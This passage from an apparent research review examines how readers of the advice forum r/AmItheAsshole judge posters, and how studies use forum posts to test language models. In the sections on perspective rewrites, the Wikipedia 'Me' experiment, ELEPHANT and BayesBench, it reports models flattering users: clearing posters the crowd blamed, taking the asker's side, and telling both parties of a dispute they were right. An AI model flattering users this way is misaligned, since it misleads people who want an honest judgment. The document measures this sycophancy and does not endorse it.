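The test for contradiction can also count against honest posters. The forum asks posters to give both sides, and one who does so will usually report that the other person disagreed. If the yogurt poster added, "She says I've been taking her food for months," the post would be more honest, but it could count as unreliable because it would contain another character's contradiction. The original sentence would probably pass both tests despite its omission, because it has no hedging and no second opinion.

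TUNA couldn't have detected that omission because Brei and colleagues told annotators to assume that a narrator was reliable unless the text showed otherwise, and not to invent hypotheticals to fill in missing details. These instructions made the labels more consistent, but they ruled out the kind of inference that a suspicious forum reader makes. TUNA also leaves out Hansen's extratextual type, in which the doubt comes from the reader's own knowledge and values. The students who couldn't believe that Julie and Mark's relationship would survive unharmed were reading this way.

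Verbal tics might still affect the verdict. Giorgi and colleagues found more tentative words in YTA posts, and TUNA's verbal tics include hedging. But posters may hedge because they are hiding something, feel guilty or are careful about what they remember. Matching TUNA's labels with the crowd verdicts would show whether readers blame hedging narrators more often, but not why.

### Judging the person through the act

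Even readers who believe every word of a post may judge the poster's character. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier argue in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* (2015) that this is a normal part of moral judgment. People want to know what others are like, so they often give more weight to what an act reveals about someone's character than to how much harm it does or whether it breaks a rule.

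People can judge an act and a person differently. In an experiment that Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier published in 2011, participants compared a man who beat up his unfaithful girlfriend with one who beat up his girlfriend's cat. They thought attacking the woman was the worse act, but attacking the cat revealed a worse character.

The forum's wording seems to encourage judgments of character, since "you're the asshole" (YTA) is literally a statement about a person. Readers may take it as just a rude way of saying "you were in the wrong", but if some take it literally, a minor offence that makes the poster look cruel or petty could attract more YTA votes than a serious one committed under pressure.

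*Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives* (2023) offers some evidence from the forum. Negative character traits attracted commenters' attention and increased blame, while traits that evoked sympathy reduced blame. However, the paper links these traits to events in the story. For example, a person who forces somebody to do something comes across as controlling, so readers who blame a controlling poster may simply object to the forcing.

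Readers can also use their impression of a poster's character to estimate what happened. A reader who thinks the yogurt poster sounds selfish may consider it more likely that there were other yogurts, and vote YTA because of those. This reader is judging the poster's conduct, but the vote looks the same as one cast out of dislike for the poster.

### What readers write about posters

Comments can show some of the reasoning behind votes. Botzer and colleagues compared the vocabulary of favourable and unfavourable verdicts in about 1.26 million comments on r/AmItheAsshole. The words most typical of unfavourable comments include "you", "because" and "petty". "Petty" may describe a person or something they did, and "you" may be on the list partly because it is in the name of the YTA vote, so the list is only weak evidence that commenters discuss character.

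The researchers also used software to sort comments from ten other Reddit forums into favourable and unfavourable, then read them. They concluded that the poster's perceived intent was critical. In unfavourable comments, people typically explained what the poster had done wrong and told the poster to reflect on it, though some only insulted the poster. When someone else seemed to have deliberately wronged the poster, commenters often expressed sympathy for the poster and outrage at the other person. Commenters can't observe intent, so they must have either accepted the poster's account of it or inferred it. The researchers describe their impressions without giving counts.

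*Morality in The Mundane*, which analyses nearly 3.7 million comments on the forum, found that commenters were more likely to mention appearance when the poster was a woman and the story concerned safety. Such comments show that readers pay attention to more than the conduct in dispute, though they don't prove that appearance influenced the vote.

Readers of such forums also notice gaps in the stories. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, describes a familiar turn in these posts, where the other person suddenly shrieks or throws a tantrum for no clear reason. It says that readers often feel a gap where that person's perspective could fit, and that commenters are often perceptive about a poster's choice of words. The yogurt post has this structure. Michet, in *The "genre" of too-strange-to-be-true drama stories on Reddit*, likewise sees a built-in mystery in stories told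 by only one person. Some readers doubt the whole account. When the story of the switched babies moved too fast, one commenter quoted by Reagle compared it to a television series that has to cram everything into its last episode.

These observations show that some readers question what posters tell them, but not how many do. Automated tools may eventually help count them. In *Social Story Frames*, Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) built a model that generates likely reader responses to Reddit stories, including guesses about the author's intent, explanations of events and judgments of characters. People rated at least 94% of these responses plausible, meaning that a reader could respond that way. Counting how often forum readers doubt a poster would still require labelling the comments they actually wrote.

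### Readers who resemble the poster

Hou and colleagues tested whether verdicts depend on the reader as well as the text, using comments by 18,111 people whose age and gender were known from their own posts. Commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to vote NTA when they had the same gender as the poster, and slightly more likely when they were close to the poster in age. The analysis accounted for the topic, length and score of the post, and for general differences between male and female commenters.

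Commenters who shared the poster's gender were 5.4 points more likely to vote NTA when the other party in the dispute had a different gender. When both parties had the same gender, sharing it made no significant difference. This looks like commenters siding with their own gender against another, because a general liking for posters of their own gender should appear in both kinds of dispute.

But readers could also be inferring different events. A woman and a man reading about a woman's quarrel with her husband may each fill in the missing facts from their own experience. The study rules out the idea that votes depend on the text alone, but it can't show whether they differ because of loyalty or because readers infer different facts.

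The effect on a crowd verdict is probably small. Women wrote 81% of the comments in the sample. If that holds for voters generally, and the 5.4-point effect is the same for men and women, a woman in a dispute with a man would get an NTA share about 3.3 percentage points higher than a man in the mirror-image dispute, because (0.81 − 0.19) × 5.4 ≈ 3.3. That could change the label on a closely divided post, but not on most others. Hou and colleagues also cite a causal analysis by Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2025), which found that the poster's gender doesn't bias judgments on the forum. If that is right, men receive more YTA verdicts mainly because they post different kinds of stories.

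## The same conflicts retold in another voice

An experimenter can separate style from conduct by retelling one conflict with the same reported facts but a different narrator. If readers' verdicts change, a difference in conduct can't be the reason.

### Experiments with human readers

Several researchers have compared how people respond to first-person and third-person stories, but they mostly measured sympathy or trust rather than blame, and their results were mixed.

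*Stories in Action* argues that first-person narration helps the audience identify with the narrator and brings their attitudes closer to the narrator's. If that holds on the forum, readers should be kinder to first-person narrators, unless they suspect that people who describe their own conduct are trying to justify it. In *Reader reactions to psychological perspective*, however, readers identified less with a character who told the story in the first person.

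The same experiment also measured how reasonable the character seemed, which is closer to what forum users judge. Readers found characters less reasonable when the text gave access to their thoughts. A post full of "I felt" and "I thought" might therefore make its author seem less reasonable because it reports thoughts, not because it uses the first person. If so, changing "I felt" to "Anna felt" wouldn't help.

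In *Difficult Empathy*, 76 Dutch high-school students read the opening of Knut Hamsun's novel *Hunger* in either the first or the third person. The novel's narrator is erratic and may be unreliable. The change of voice did not have the effect the researchers predicted, but with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Voice may also affect readers in ways unrelated to trust. *He Sees the Forest, I See the Trees* (Niese, 2025) found that narrative perspective shifts how abstractly people interpret a text. A reader might think of the same act as "ignoring a call" in one version and "neglecting a friend" in the other, and judge it differently without suspecting anyone. Suspicion and sympathy could also partly cancel out, so a small overall difference might hide two larger effects.

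### Retelling 2,939 posts for language models

Researchers can test AI language models on far more stories than they can show to people. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 r/AmItheAsshole posts from the first three months of 2025. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite every post in 11 ways, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B for verdicts. All five models are now old.

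A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. Models don't always give the same verdict on the same post, so the table includes how often their verdicts varied when the post was unchanged.

| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model judged the same post again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
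| A sentence meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| Forum language removed, "I" kept | 21.3% |
| Third person, with the poster as "the main person" | 27.3% |

The last two rows average 24.3%, the figure van Nuenen and Sachdeva give for changes in point of view. It ranged from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen. Trivial edits made no more difference than asking again, so the models weren't simply reacting to any change in the text.

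Many of these flips would disappear if a researcher merged the forum's labels into two, blamed and cleared. For example, a change from "everyone is at fault" to "the poster is at fault" counts as a flip, although the poster is blamed in both. About 55% of the point-of-view flips moved the poster between blamed and cleared, or roughly 13% of all verdicts on the retold posts.

Of the flips that crossed this line, 1,852 (about 60%) went towards blaming the poster and 1,254 went away from it. But the models had blamed only the other party in 55.6% of the original posts, and had cleared everyone in some others. If every verdict had the same chance of crossing the line, at least that share of the crossings would go towards blame anyway. The 60% is therefore poor evidence that retelling a story makes models harsher.

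### What else changed besides the pronoun

The most informative row in the table is the one where the narrator keeps "I". Removing the forum's language flipped 21.3% of verdicts even though the poster was still telling the story. Switching to the third person flipped only six percentage points more, and that rewrite also removed spin, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the rewriting model to use "clear and neutral language". In one of their examples, "my ex" became "their partner".

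The researchers also changed their questions to match each format. For an original post, they named the forum and asked whether the poster was "the asshole", offering the forum's acronyms as answers. For a first-person rewrite, they called the story an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "At_Fault". For third-person rewrites, they used a third set of labels.

Such differences can change many of a model's verdicts. In another part of the study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva left the posts alone and changed only how they asked for a verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system message, a separate field for standing instructions, flipped 22.5%. These figures come from 100 posts with equal numbers of four verdicts, which over-represents the kinds that flip easily. Across all the rewrites in the main test, 54% of "no one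 at fault" verdicts flipped, compared with 8.9% of "other at fault" verdicts. A new question would probably flip fewer verdicts in a typical set of posts, but it could still account for much of the 24.3%.

Grammatical person may therefore explain only a small part of the result. A better test would use the same question and labels for an "I" version and a "she" version of the same story that were otherwise identical.

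### "I don't think I did anything wrong"

Some of the rewrites kept the voice but changed how narrators presented themselves. When the narrator said something like "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone rose by 1.9 percentage points. van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-defence as a sign of low credibility. That would resemble a human reader's suspicion of someone who makes excuses.

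But the edit often removed text as well as adding a sentence. The rewriting model had instructions to cut anything that contradicted the new claim, such as "I probably overreacted". One post lost the line "I felt bad for blowing up". In another, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious, and ended by asking whether he was wrong. The edited version replaced his question with a claim of innocence, and three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

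Someone who snaps at a friend and regrets it has behaved differently, at least afterwards, from someone who snaps and feels no regret. A reader could fully believe both versions and still blame the unrepentant narrator more. The 1.9 points may reflect the narrator's lack of remorse rather than readers' distrust.

Some of the persuasive sentences are clearly evidence. In one kind of rewrite, the narrator admits that "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way". For the yogurt poster, that would be the omitted fact. A verdict that changes after such an admission may be a good one.

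People don't always punish self-serving language, either. The accused man in the experiment by Flusberg and colleagues gained support by calling himself a victim. Claiming to be a victim isn't the same as denying fault, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, they are a reason not to assume people would react to the 1.9-point edit as the models did.

### Changing one name in a transcript

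Farzi, Dietz and Carton made a much smaller change in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*. They took discussions between Wikipedia editors in which one person eventually made a personal attack, and replaced a single username with "Me", leaving every message the same. They then asked four models, three of them small, whose behaviour was more problematic.

When all the usernames were in place, the models chose the attacker 66.7% of the time. When the attacker was labelled "Me" instead, this fell by 8.2 points to 58.5%. With the attack removed from the transcript, it fell by 9.9 points, from 48.2% to 38.3%. The models were almost as likely as before to say that an attack had taken place, so they hadn't simply missed it. When the attack was visible, the effect ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-4.1 mini to 19.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

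This is better evidence of an effect of perspective, because the wording of the dispute stayed the same and both sides' messages were available. The effect is also the opposite of what suspicion would produce. In a conversation with a chatbot, "Me" most naturally refers to the user, and Farzi and colleagues relate the result to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A forum voter who reads "I" has no comparable reason to please the writer.

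A model's verdict on the same story can also change with the role it is given. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 forum dilemmas on which human raters had divided the blame evenly. The models rated blame from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others). GPT-4o averaged 2.72 as an outsider, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when told to imagine being the opponent. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern, with averages of 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28. Each model's ratings shifted in favor of the person it was playing, much as people's did when they imagined being either the rude person or the target. The study had no human ratings from the same exercise for comparison.

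### Newer models and a different way of counting

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, September 2026) compared first-person and third-person versions of 200 forum posts whose top comment had blamed the poster. The third-person version called the poster "Person A" and ended with "Did Person A act wrongly?" A model answered each version separately, and another model judged which answer put less fault on the poster.

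Each pair of answers scored 1 if the first-person answer was softer on the poster, 0 if the third-person answer was softer, and ½ if they assigned the same fault. If F is the share of pairs in which the first-person answer was softer and T the share in which the third-person answer was, the average score is

½ + (F − T)/2

A score above 0.50 means that a model's first-person answers were softer more often than its third-person answers. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, a difference of 12 percentage points. The three most advanced models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 0.47 and 0.50. At 0.47, the lowest score, third-person answers were softer more often, by 6 points.

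These scores are compatible with the 24.3% of flipped verdicts because they measure something different. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted every change, whereas Isley and colleagues measured whether the changes favoured one side. If 12% of answers became softer and another 12% became harsher, the score would be exactly 0.50. A model can therefore favour neither side on average and still give many posters a different answer depending on the voice.

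The comparison also leaves out some changes by design. The judging model was told to choose "same" when unsure, and to treat blaming both parties as equivalent to blaming the poster if both answers found the poster's act wrong. Isley and colleagues give a difficult example in which a friend tackled a pupil during a game, the pupil's phone broke, and the pupil asked the friend to pay for it. The first-person answer was YTA. The third-person answer said that Person A had not acted wrongly "in a moral sense", but that asking the friend to pay misplaced the responsibility. The judging model called these the same, and the researchers acknowledge a reader could disagree.

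The scores also depend on the model's other instructions, so a result that is even-handed under one set may not hold under another. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to show more engagement with the user's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, meaning it became more lenient toward first-person posters. When it drafted its answer first and then rewrote only the tone, the score was 0.48.

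### Does a retelling keep the content?

van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe their changes in point of view as content-preserving, though they acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly alter who seems responsible, what people seem to have intended and how close the reader feels to them. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. They agreed much less about side effects. One found unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, and they picked out the same ones no more often than chance would predict.

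Even a flawless rewrite preserves the content only for some readers. When a story is retold as "Person A's roommate screamed at Person A for eating one of her yogurts," a reader who judges the story as told has the same facts as before, so changing the blame score from 0.10 would be a mistake.

A reader who infers the underlying events from a third-person retelling no longer knows that the narrator is the one who ate the yogurt. In the original example, this reader assumed that a poster with a habit of taking food would leave the habit out 90% of the time, and put blame at 0.66. If the same reader takes the third-person version for the work of a neutral observer, who would leave out a known habit only 10% of the time, blame falls to 0.26. The verdict changes from YTA to NTA, although the reader's norms are the same and the reasoning is correct in both cases.

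The change can also go the other way. If a poster writes "I didn't realise it was hers", the claim comes from the only person who knows. If an outsider writes "Person A didn't realise it was hers", a reader may wonder how the outsider could tell. A careful reader might therefore believe the claim less in the retelling and blame Person A more. Counting flips therefore can't show whether a reader is biased or drawing reasonable conclusions about the source.

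A good objection to this defence of readers is that anyone who trusts the third-person version more has been misled. The rewriting model had only the poster's account to work from, so its version is just as one-sided as the original. But readers have no way of knowing this. *Virtuous victims*, a study of how people judge victims of wrongdoing, describes its own third-person stories as coming from a "presumptively objective narrator". Readers of a retold forum post may well presume the same, and here they would be wrong.

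This matters to anyone who hopes to clean up forum labels by rewriting posts in the third person. Rewriting could help if the labels are meant to capture blame for the story as told, because it removes the narrator's tone. But if they are meant to capture blame for the underlying events, it would leave any omission in place and hide the best reason readers have to suspect one. Isley and colleagues may partly avoid this problem, because their instructions to the rewriting model give "Person A claims" as a possible phrasing, which would tell readers whose account they were reading.

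An experiment could separate the effects of voice and source by using three versions of the same post. The first is written in the first person. The second is in the third person, with a note that it is Person A's own account. The third uses the same third-person text, with a note that a neutral observer saw everything and wrote it down. Readers who judge the story as told should give the same verdict on all three. Readers who infer events should treat the first two alike and the observer's version differently (0.66, 0.66 and 0.26 with the yogurt numbers). A difference between the first two would be an effect of voice, since readers would know the source in both.

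### Why the models can't stand in for voters

The model experiments don't show how people on the forum read a post. A model may have learned from forum text that certain phrases tend to go with certain verdicts, and it could follow those patterns without estimating what the narrator left out. Its verdicts would then change with the wording in ways that look like suspicion of the narrator.

The models also differ too much to represent "the reader". Pairs of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models agreed on 63% to 77% of verdicts on the same posts. In the Wikipedia transcripts, one model hardly favoured "Me" while another strongly favoured it. These results don't show which model, if any, is closest to a human voter.

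Agreement on the final verdict wouldn't settle the matter, because readers can reach the same verdict by different methods. The human verdict is itself hard to determine. Isley and colleagues showed 200 people a selection of posts on which the forum's top comment and a model had both blamed the poster. In 27% of cases, the participants thought the poster was not in the wrong.

A more useful comparison would test whether people and models respond alike when the voice or the source changes. Researchers could ask a large group of people and current models the same questions about the same posts, told in each voice. Full-length posts would work best, because short summaries leave little room for the excuses and loaded words that might make readers distrust a narrator.

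## Scruples, Delphi and ELEPHANT: what model builders take the verdict to mean

People who build or test AI systems with forum posts have to decide what a verdict stands for, usually without knowing how readers reached it. An interpretation that suits one use can undermine another. Scruples is a dataset for training models to predict the votes. Delphi, a model trained partly on forum material, judges one-line descriptions of conduct. ELEPHANT tests whether chatbots flatter their users and treats the forum's verdict as the right answer.

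### Scruples: forecasting how the votes split

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 posts from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 votes on them. Each record holds the post's title, its text and a tally of the votes. For 94.4% of the posts, software could also turn the title into a short phrase for what the poster did, such as "not offering to pick up my friend".

Unlike the forum's own label, Lourie and colleagues' tally counts votes rather than upvotes. They used only direct replies to the post, to make the votes more relevant and more independent. Voters can still read each other's replies first, although the forum's page puts the reply box above the comments.

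Lourie and colleagues also avoided the problem with the word "edit" in the study of 38,060 posts. They used the copy a forum bot saves of each post as first submitted, and dropped posts for which they couldn't find one. They kept INFO as a separate verdict, and it made up 2.1% of votes. The true share is probably a little higher, because in a hand-checked sample their software found only 78% of the INFO votes, the lowest rate for any verdict.

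Even a unanimous tally can be hard to interpret. One poster said "Sorry, not interested" to an insurance salesperson and shut the door, and a friend called this rude. All seven voters chose NTA. Lourie and colleagues take the votes as blaming the salesperson, but the voters may have been blaming the friend, or may only have meant that the poster did nothing wrong.

Researchers often train a classifier on the winning verdict alone. Lourie and colleagues wanted a model that predicts the whole split and also indicates how sure it is. A forecast of 50% YTA is ambiguous, because it could describe a post that will divide readers evenly, or one on which they will nearly all agree in a direction the model can't predict. Their model therefore produces a positive number α for each of the five verdicts. The expected share of verdict j is

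α_j / (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + α₅)

and larger numbers mean more confidence. With only two verdicts, values of 1 and 1 make every split equally likely, while values of 50 and 50 put the YTA share at 50%, give or take about 5 points. Training adjusts the model to make the observed vote counts as probable as possible.

The best model, from 2020, scored 1.03 on the main measure, where lower is better. Ignoring the story and always forecasting the overall vote shares would score about 1.13, and Lourie and colleagues estimate that a perfect forecaster would score 0.74. The model closed about a quarter of the gap between those two scores. The researchers suggest that complex narratives are hard for models to understand, since models did much better on short descriptions of acts.

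Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close using the text alone. The perfect forecaster is given each post's vote split, whatever caused it, and the estimate assumes that people vote independently. If an early comment swayed later voters, even the most skilled reader couldn't tell that from the post.

One of the weaker results bears on whether readers judge the narrator. A classifier given only stylistic measurements, such as sentence length and punctuation, predicted verdicts about as well as one that ignored the post. Verdicts therefore don't seem to depend much on these features, though the measurements wouldn't capture a smug or apologetic tone.

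### Two kinds of disagreement in one tally

Lourie and colleagues chose the forum for its real anecdotes, arguing that fiction and non-fiction probably misrepresent the situations people encounter, but they don't discuss the poster's stake in the verdict. They also accept that readers infer details the text leaves out. For example, they write that someone who reads "closing the door in a salesperson's face" can infer that the visit was perhaps unsolicited.

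Scruples treats disagreement among voters as a real feature of moral life rather than as noise. But voters can disagree about norms or about what happened. In one post the paper prints, the poster doesn't tip when collecting a takeaway order. Two voters blamed the poster and three didn't. The story leaves little doubt about what happened, so they probably disagreed about whether the poster should have tipped.

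Another poster has built a workout around one type of cable machine. The gym has five of them, the workout takes 30 to 45 minutes, and the poster tries to go in the early afternoon, when it is quieter. Of nine voters, five blamed the poster, one blamed someone else, one blamed nobody and two asked for more information. Lourie and colleagues point out that readers have to infer that the poster will occupy a machine for a long time. The poster also doesn't say whether anyone is waiting for it, so readers may assume different things.

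The training method can distinguish a divided crowd from an uncertain model, but it can't separate disagreement about norms from disagreement about facts. It uses only vote counts, and as in the yogurt example, different mixes of norms and beliefs can produce the same counts. Telling readers whether anyone was waiting would help separate the two, because it should remove only the disagreement about facts.

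The votes on a single post also give only a rough estimate of opinion. The median post has eight votes, and if opinion is evenly divided, the YTA share among eight independent voters has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

Scruples can forecast votes without settling which of the four targets in the yogurt example voters judged. A model that predicts 66% YTA is right if 66% vote YTA, for whatever reason. But Lourie and colleagues also describe the tally as the number of people who thought someone broke a norm. Anyone who uses it to teach a model norms about the reported conduct has to assume that voters judged the story as told. If voters instead judged what they inferred had happened, the model learns the forum's suspicions along with its norms.

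### Delphi: judging an act in a line or two

Delphi gives short judgments, such as "it's rude", on conduct a user describes in a phrase or sentence. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Many of the situations came from forum posts, but paid crowdworkers made the judgments, so Delphi's training labels do not include the forum's verdicts.

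About 87% of the examples come from the Social Chemistry dataset. Its makers took prompts from r/AmItheAsshole, a confessions forum, a collection of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Crowdworkers responded with rules of thumb, each combining an act, such as "running the blender at 5am", with a judgment, such as "it's rude". Another source, ETHICS, contains scenarios of one or two sentences as well as Reddit stories of up to six paragraphs, but Jiang and colleagues used only the short scenarios. Scruples provided less than 2% of the examples, which were used for a side task of comparing two acts.

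Delphi learned from brief descriptions, sometimes with a line or two of context, rather than from whole forum posts. The forum's verdicts on whole posts would have matched such descriptions poorly. Scruples stores the vote tally and a short phrase describing the act in the same record, so a careless researcher could easily train a model on the pair.

One of its posts shows what would go wrong. The poster's building has little parking, and the poster has already told a man who doesn't live there that he can't park. His car is back, and the poster asks about having it towed without a warning. Fourteen voters sided with the poster, one asked for more information and none blamed them. If a researcher attached that result to "having someone's car towed", a model would learn that towing people's cars is fine. The voters had approved of towing a non-resident who already knew he couldn't park there.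 Since posters tend to mention facts in their own favour, this mistake would mostly make acts look more acceptable than voters think they are.

Lourie and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting new judgments. They paired the acts at random and asked five crowdworkers which act in each pair was less ethical. For one pair, the workers had to imagine how loud a toddler was being in a library. All five thought it was worse to tell the toddler's mother and grandmother to keep the child quiet than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

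Some of the mismatch remains in Delphi's data. Jiang and colleagues included many acts both with and without their situation. For instance, changing plans for a good reason appears on its own and again with a line about being annoyed by spontaneous changes, and both versions have the label "it's okay". A judgment that somebody made about an act in a particular situation can therefore become the label for the act alone.

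Cutting a story down to an act doesn't remove the poster's influence either. Scruples takes the act from the post's title, which the poster writes. The yogurt poster would ask about eating one yogurt, and a crowdworker judging that phrase wouldn't know about the others.

Delphi is best justified if it predicts blame for the story as told, because the user supplies the facts. It classified ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but as reasonable when the description added that the two had just had a fight. But if the crowdworkers pictured typical circumstances, the answer about the act alone includes their guess about why people ignore calls. That answer could be wrong for a user who had an unusual reason and didn't mention it.

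Delphi's accuracy doesn't settle this. It matched 92.8% of the judgments that Jiang and colleagues held out of training, but those judgments came from the same datasets as the training data, so they would also reflect any guesses the crowdworkers made.

### The critique of Delphi

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole task. They argue that Delphi uses text as a stand-in for situations, and that the text leaves out the surroundings that shape a real judgment. Nobody can be sure in advance which surroundings matter. They cite an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in writing.

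They also point out that many of the judgments aren't about morality. Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not unethical. Such a label may measure whether an act is a good idea, which is outside all four targets.

They mainly object to the claim that Delphi only describes what people think. A survey can report that most people disapprove of something, but they argue that a system that answers "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its builders intended. They add that ethics develops through debate, which an average of existing opinions can't replace.

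In a revised version of the preprint, Jiang and colleagues say that they aim only to describe moral common sense, and that deriving prescriptions from it would take further argument. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), claims more narrowly that Delphi predicts the moral judgments of US participants, most of them educated and white, and says that the researchers don't necessarily endorse those judgments. They defend the mixture of labels by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between moral and social norms. The list of source datasets no longer includes Scruples.

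The narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't fully answer the critique. The point about social norms covers rudeness but not allergies. The journal version also still calls the data a textbook. When the preprint used that word, Talat and colleagues replied that descriptive models don't need textbooks. And the fact that the labels come from US participants doesn't establish whether those participants judged the words in front of them or a scene they imagined.

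### ELEPHANT: the verdict as a test for flattery

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the forum's verdicts to test chatbots for social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Their test, ELEPHANT, includes 2,000 posts whose top comment gave the verdict YTA and 2,000 whose top comment gave NTA. They treat the top comment as a "proxy for ground truth", so it counts as an error when a model clears a poster whose top comment was YTA.

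On average, eight models made this error on 42% of the YTA posts, with rates ranging from 18% to 65%. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. When models answered in their own words, Cheng and colleagues counted any acknowledgement of wrongdoing as YTA, so the error rate for those answers is conservative.

No separate human rate exists for this part of the test. The top comment defines the right answer, so the human error rate is zero by construction. Cheng and colleagues did measure human rates on another set of 3,027 advice questions, where people had written replies:

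| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures without criticising | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect or hedged language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the asker's framing | 90% | 60% |

The last row, which matters most here, shows that people challenged an assumption in the question 40% of the time and models only 10%. The questions weren't disputes with a second party, so the figures don't transfer directly to the forum. But they suggest the models were more inclined than people to take an account as given, which alone could produce some of the errors on YTA posts.

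Cheng and colleagues' first example fits this explanation. A poster couldn't find a bin in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. GPT-4o voted NTA, praised the intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. The human commenter voted YTA and explained that the lack of bins "is not an oversight", because the park expects visitors to take their rubbish home. The post doesn't give the reason for the missing bins. The commenter and the model may well have agreed about littering and disagreed about what the park intended.

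ELEPHANT's average score of 42% can't be read as a rate of flattery until somebody measures what share of YTA verdicts depend on facts that readers inferred. If 42% did, a model that never flattered anyone but took every story literally would miss exactly those posts and get the same score. The true share is unknown but probably lower, since many posters plainly admit to bad behaviour.

The top comment can also be a poor guide to what people think. Participants in the study by Isley and colleagues sometimes cleared posters whom the top comment had blamed, so many people would probably agree with the model's verdict in some of the cases ELEPHANT scores as errors. The study's third-person versions of the posts are a better check for flattery, because a model that simply takes stories literally should be equally lenient in first and third person. Llama 4 Scout, one of ELEPHANT's eight models,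 was more lenient toward first-person posters in that study.

Crowd verdicts could be a reasonable standard for a model whether voters judged the story as told or the events they inferred behind it, but disagreement with the crowd would mean different things in each case. If voters judged the story as told, they had the same facts as the model, so disagreement suggests that the model is flattering the poster or applying different norms. If they judged the inferred events, the model may also be too trusting. That would still be a fault in an adviser, but training the model to be blunter wouldn't fix it, because the model would need to ask what the poster had left out.

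### Letting each party ask

The group's later work includes a test that depends much less on the crowd. It pairs a post that the forum judged NTA with a version of the same conflict told from the other party's perspective, and a model judges each version separately. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Cheng and colleagues found that models affirmed both perspectives in nearly half of the cases.

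| When the poster asks | When the other party asks | What the two answers imply |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | YTA | The other party is in the wrong, as the forum said |
| YTA | NTA | The poster is in the wrong, contrary to the forum |
| YTA | YTA | Both are in the wrong |
| NTA | NTA | Whoever asks is in the right |

Only the last row counts as sycophantic. A model that disagrees with the forum about who was wrong can give the answers in the second row without being counted as sycophantic, so an unreliable crowd verdict does little harm. Distrust of narrators can't explain the result either, because a model that distrusted whoever was speaking would tend to answer YTA both times.

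A model may also answer NTA twice simply because it judges that nobody did anything wrong, particularly if it has to choose between YTA and NTA. About 9% of the individual votes in Scruples were that nobody was wrong, so this could explain some of the pairs but probably not most.

A model may also have learned that the forum usually sides with the person asking. NTA made up 72% of the labels in the forum's records for 2022 and 2023. A model that ignored the story and answered NTA at that rate would clear both parties in 0.72 × 0.72 = 52% of pairs. That is close to the reported result and doesn't depend on any tendency to please users, though both people in those pairs are still told they weren't at fault.

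The comparison works best if both versions report the same facts. If the second version leaves out a fact that hurts the other party, a reader who judges each story as told could reasonably answer NTA both times. Both flatmates would then come away believing they were in the right.

Other researchers have also used the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares chatbots' ordinary interfaces with default API access. It measures moral sycophancy with a sample of 1,000 of the matched pairs, and uses 1,000 YTA posts only to measure validation, indirectness and acceptance of the poster's framing.

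### Modelling the narrator

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, treat the narrator's style as something separate from the facts. They assume that two hidden quantities lie behind a post: the situation z_s, and a communication style z_f, which can be neutral, conceding or defending. They present posts from the forum in each style, one segment at a time, and ask models to predict the verdict y. Their key assumption is that

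P(y | z_s, z_f) = P(y | z_s)

Samanta and colleagues stipulate that once the situation is fixed, style makes no difference to the verdict. This corresponds to the target that allows for spin, and it states a target more clearly than Scruples, Delphi or ELEPHANT does. But they don't test the stipulation on voters. The forum's voters read each post in its original style, and if they punished a defensive tone, the labels already reflect that. A narrator who makes concessions may also be showing remorse, which some readers consider relevant to blame.

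The "situation" also comes from the poster's own account, so modelling style can correct for spin but can't recover an omitted fact.

Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models, all from older families. The models were persistently more biased towards the poster when they took part in a simulated conversation with the poster than when they only observed the same evidence. The poster's style affected the models' replies, though it may not have changed the final verdict much. Posters who conceded got more reassurance, and posters who defended themselves got more sympathy relative to the other party. The models played down the other party's reaction whatever the poster's style.

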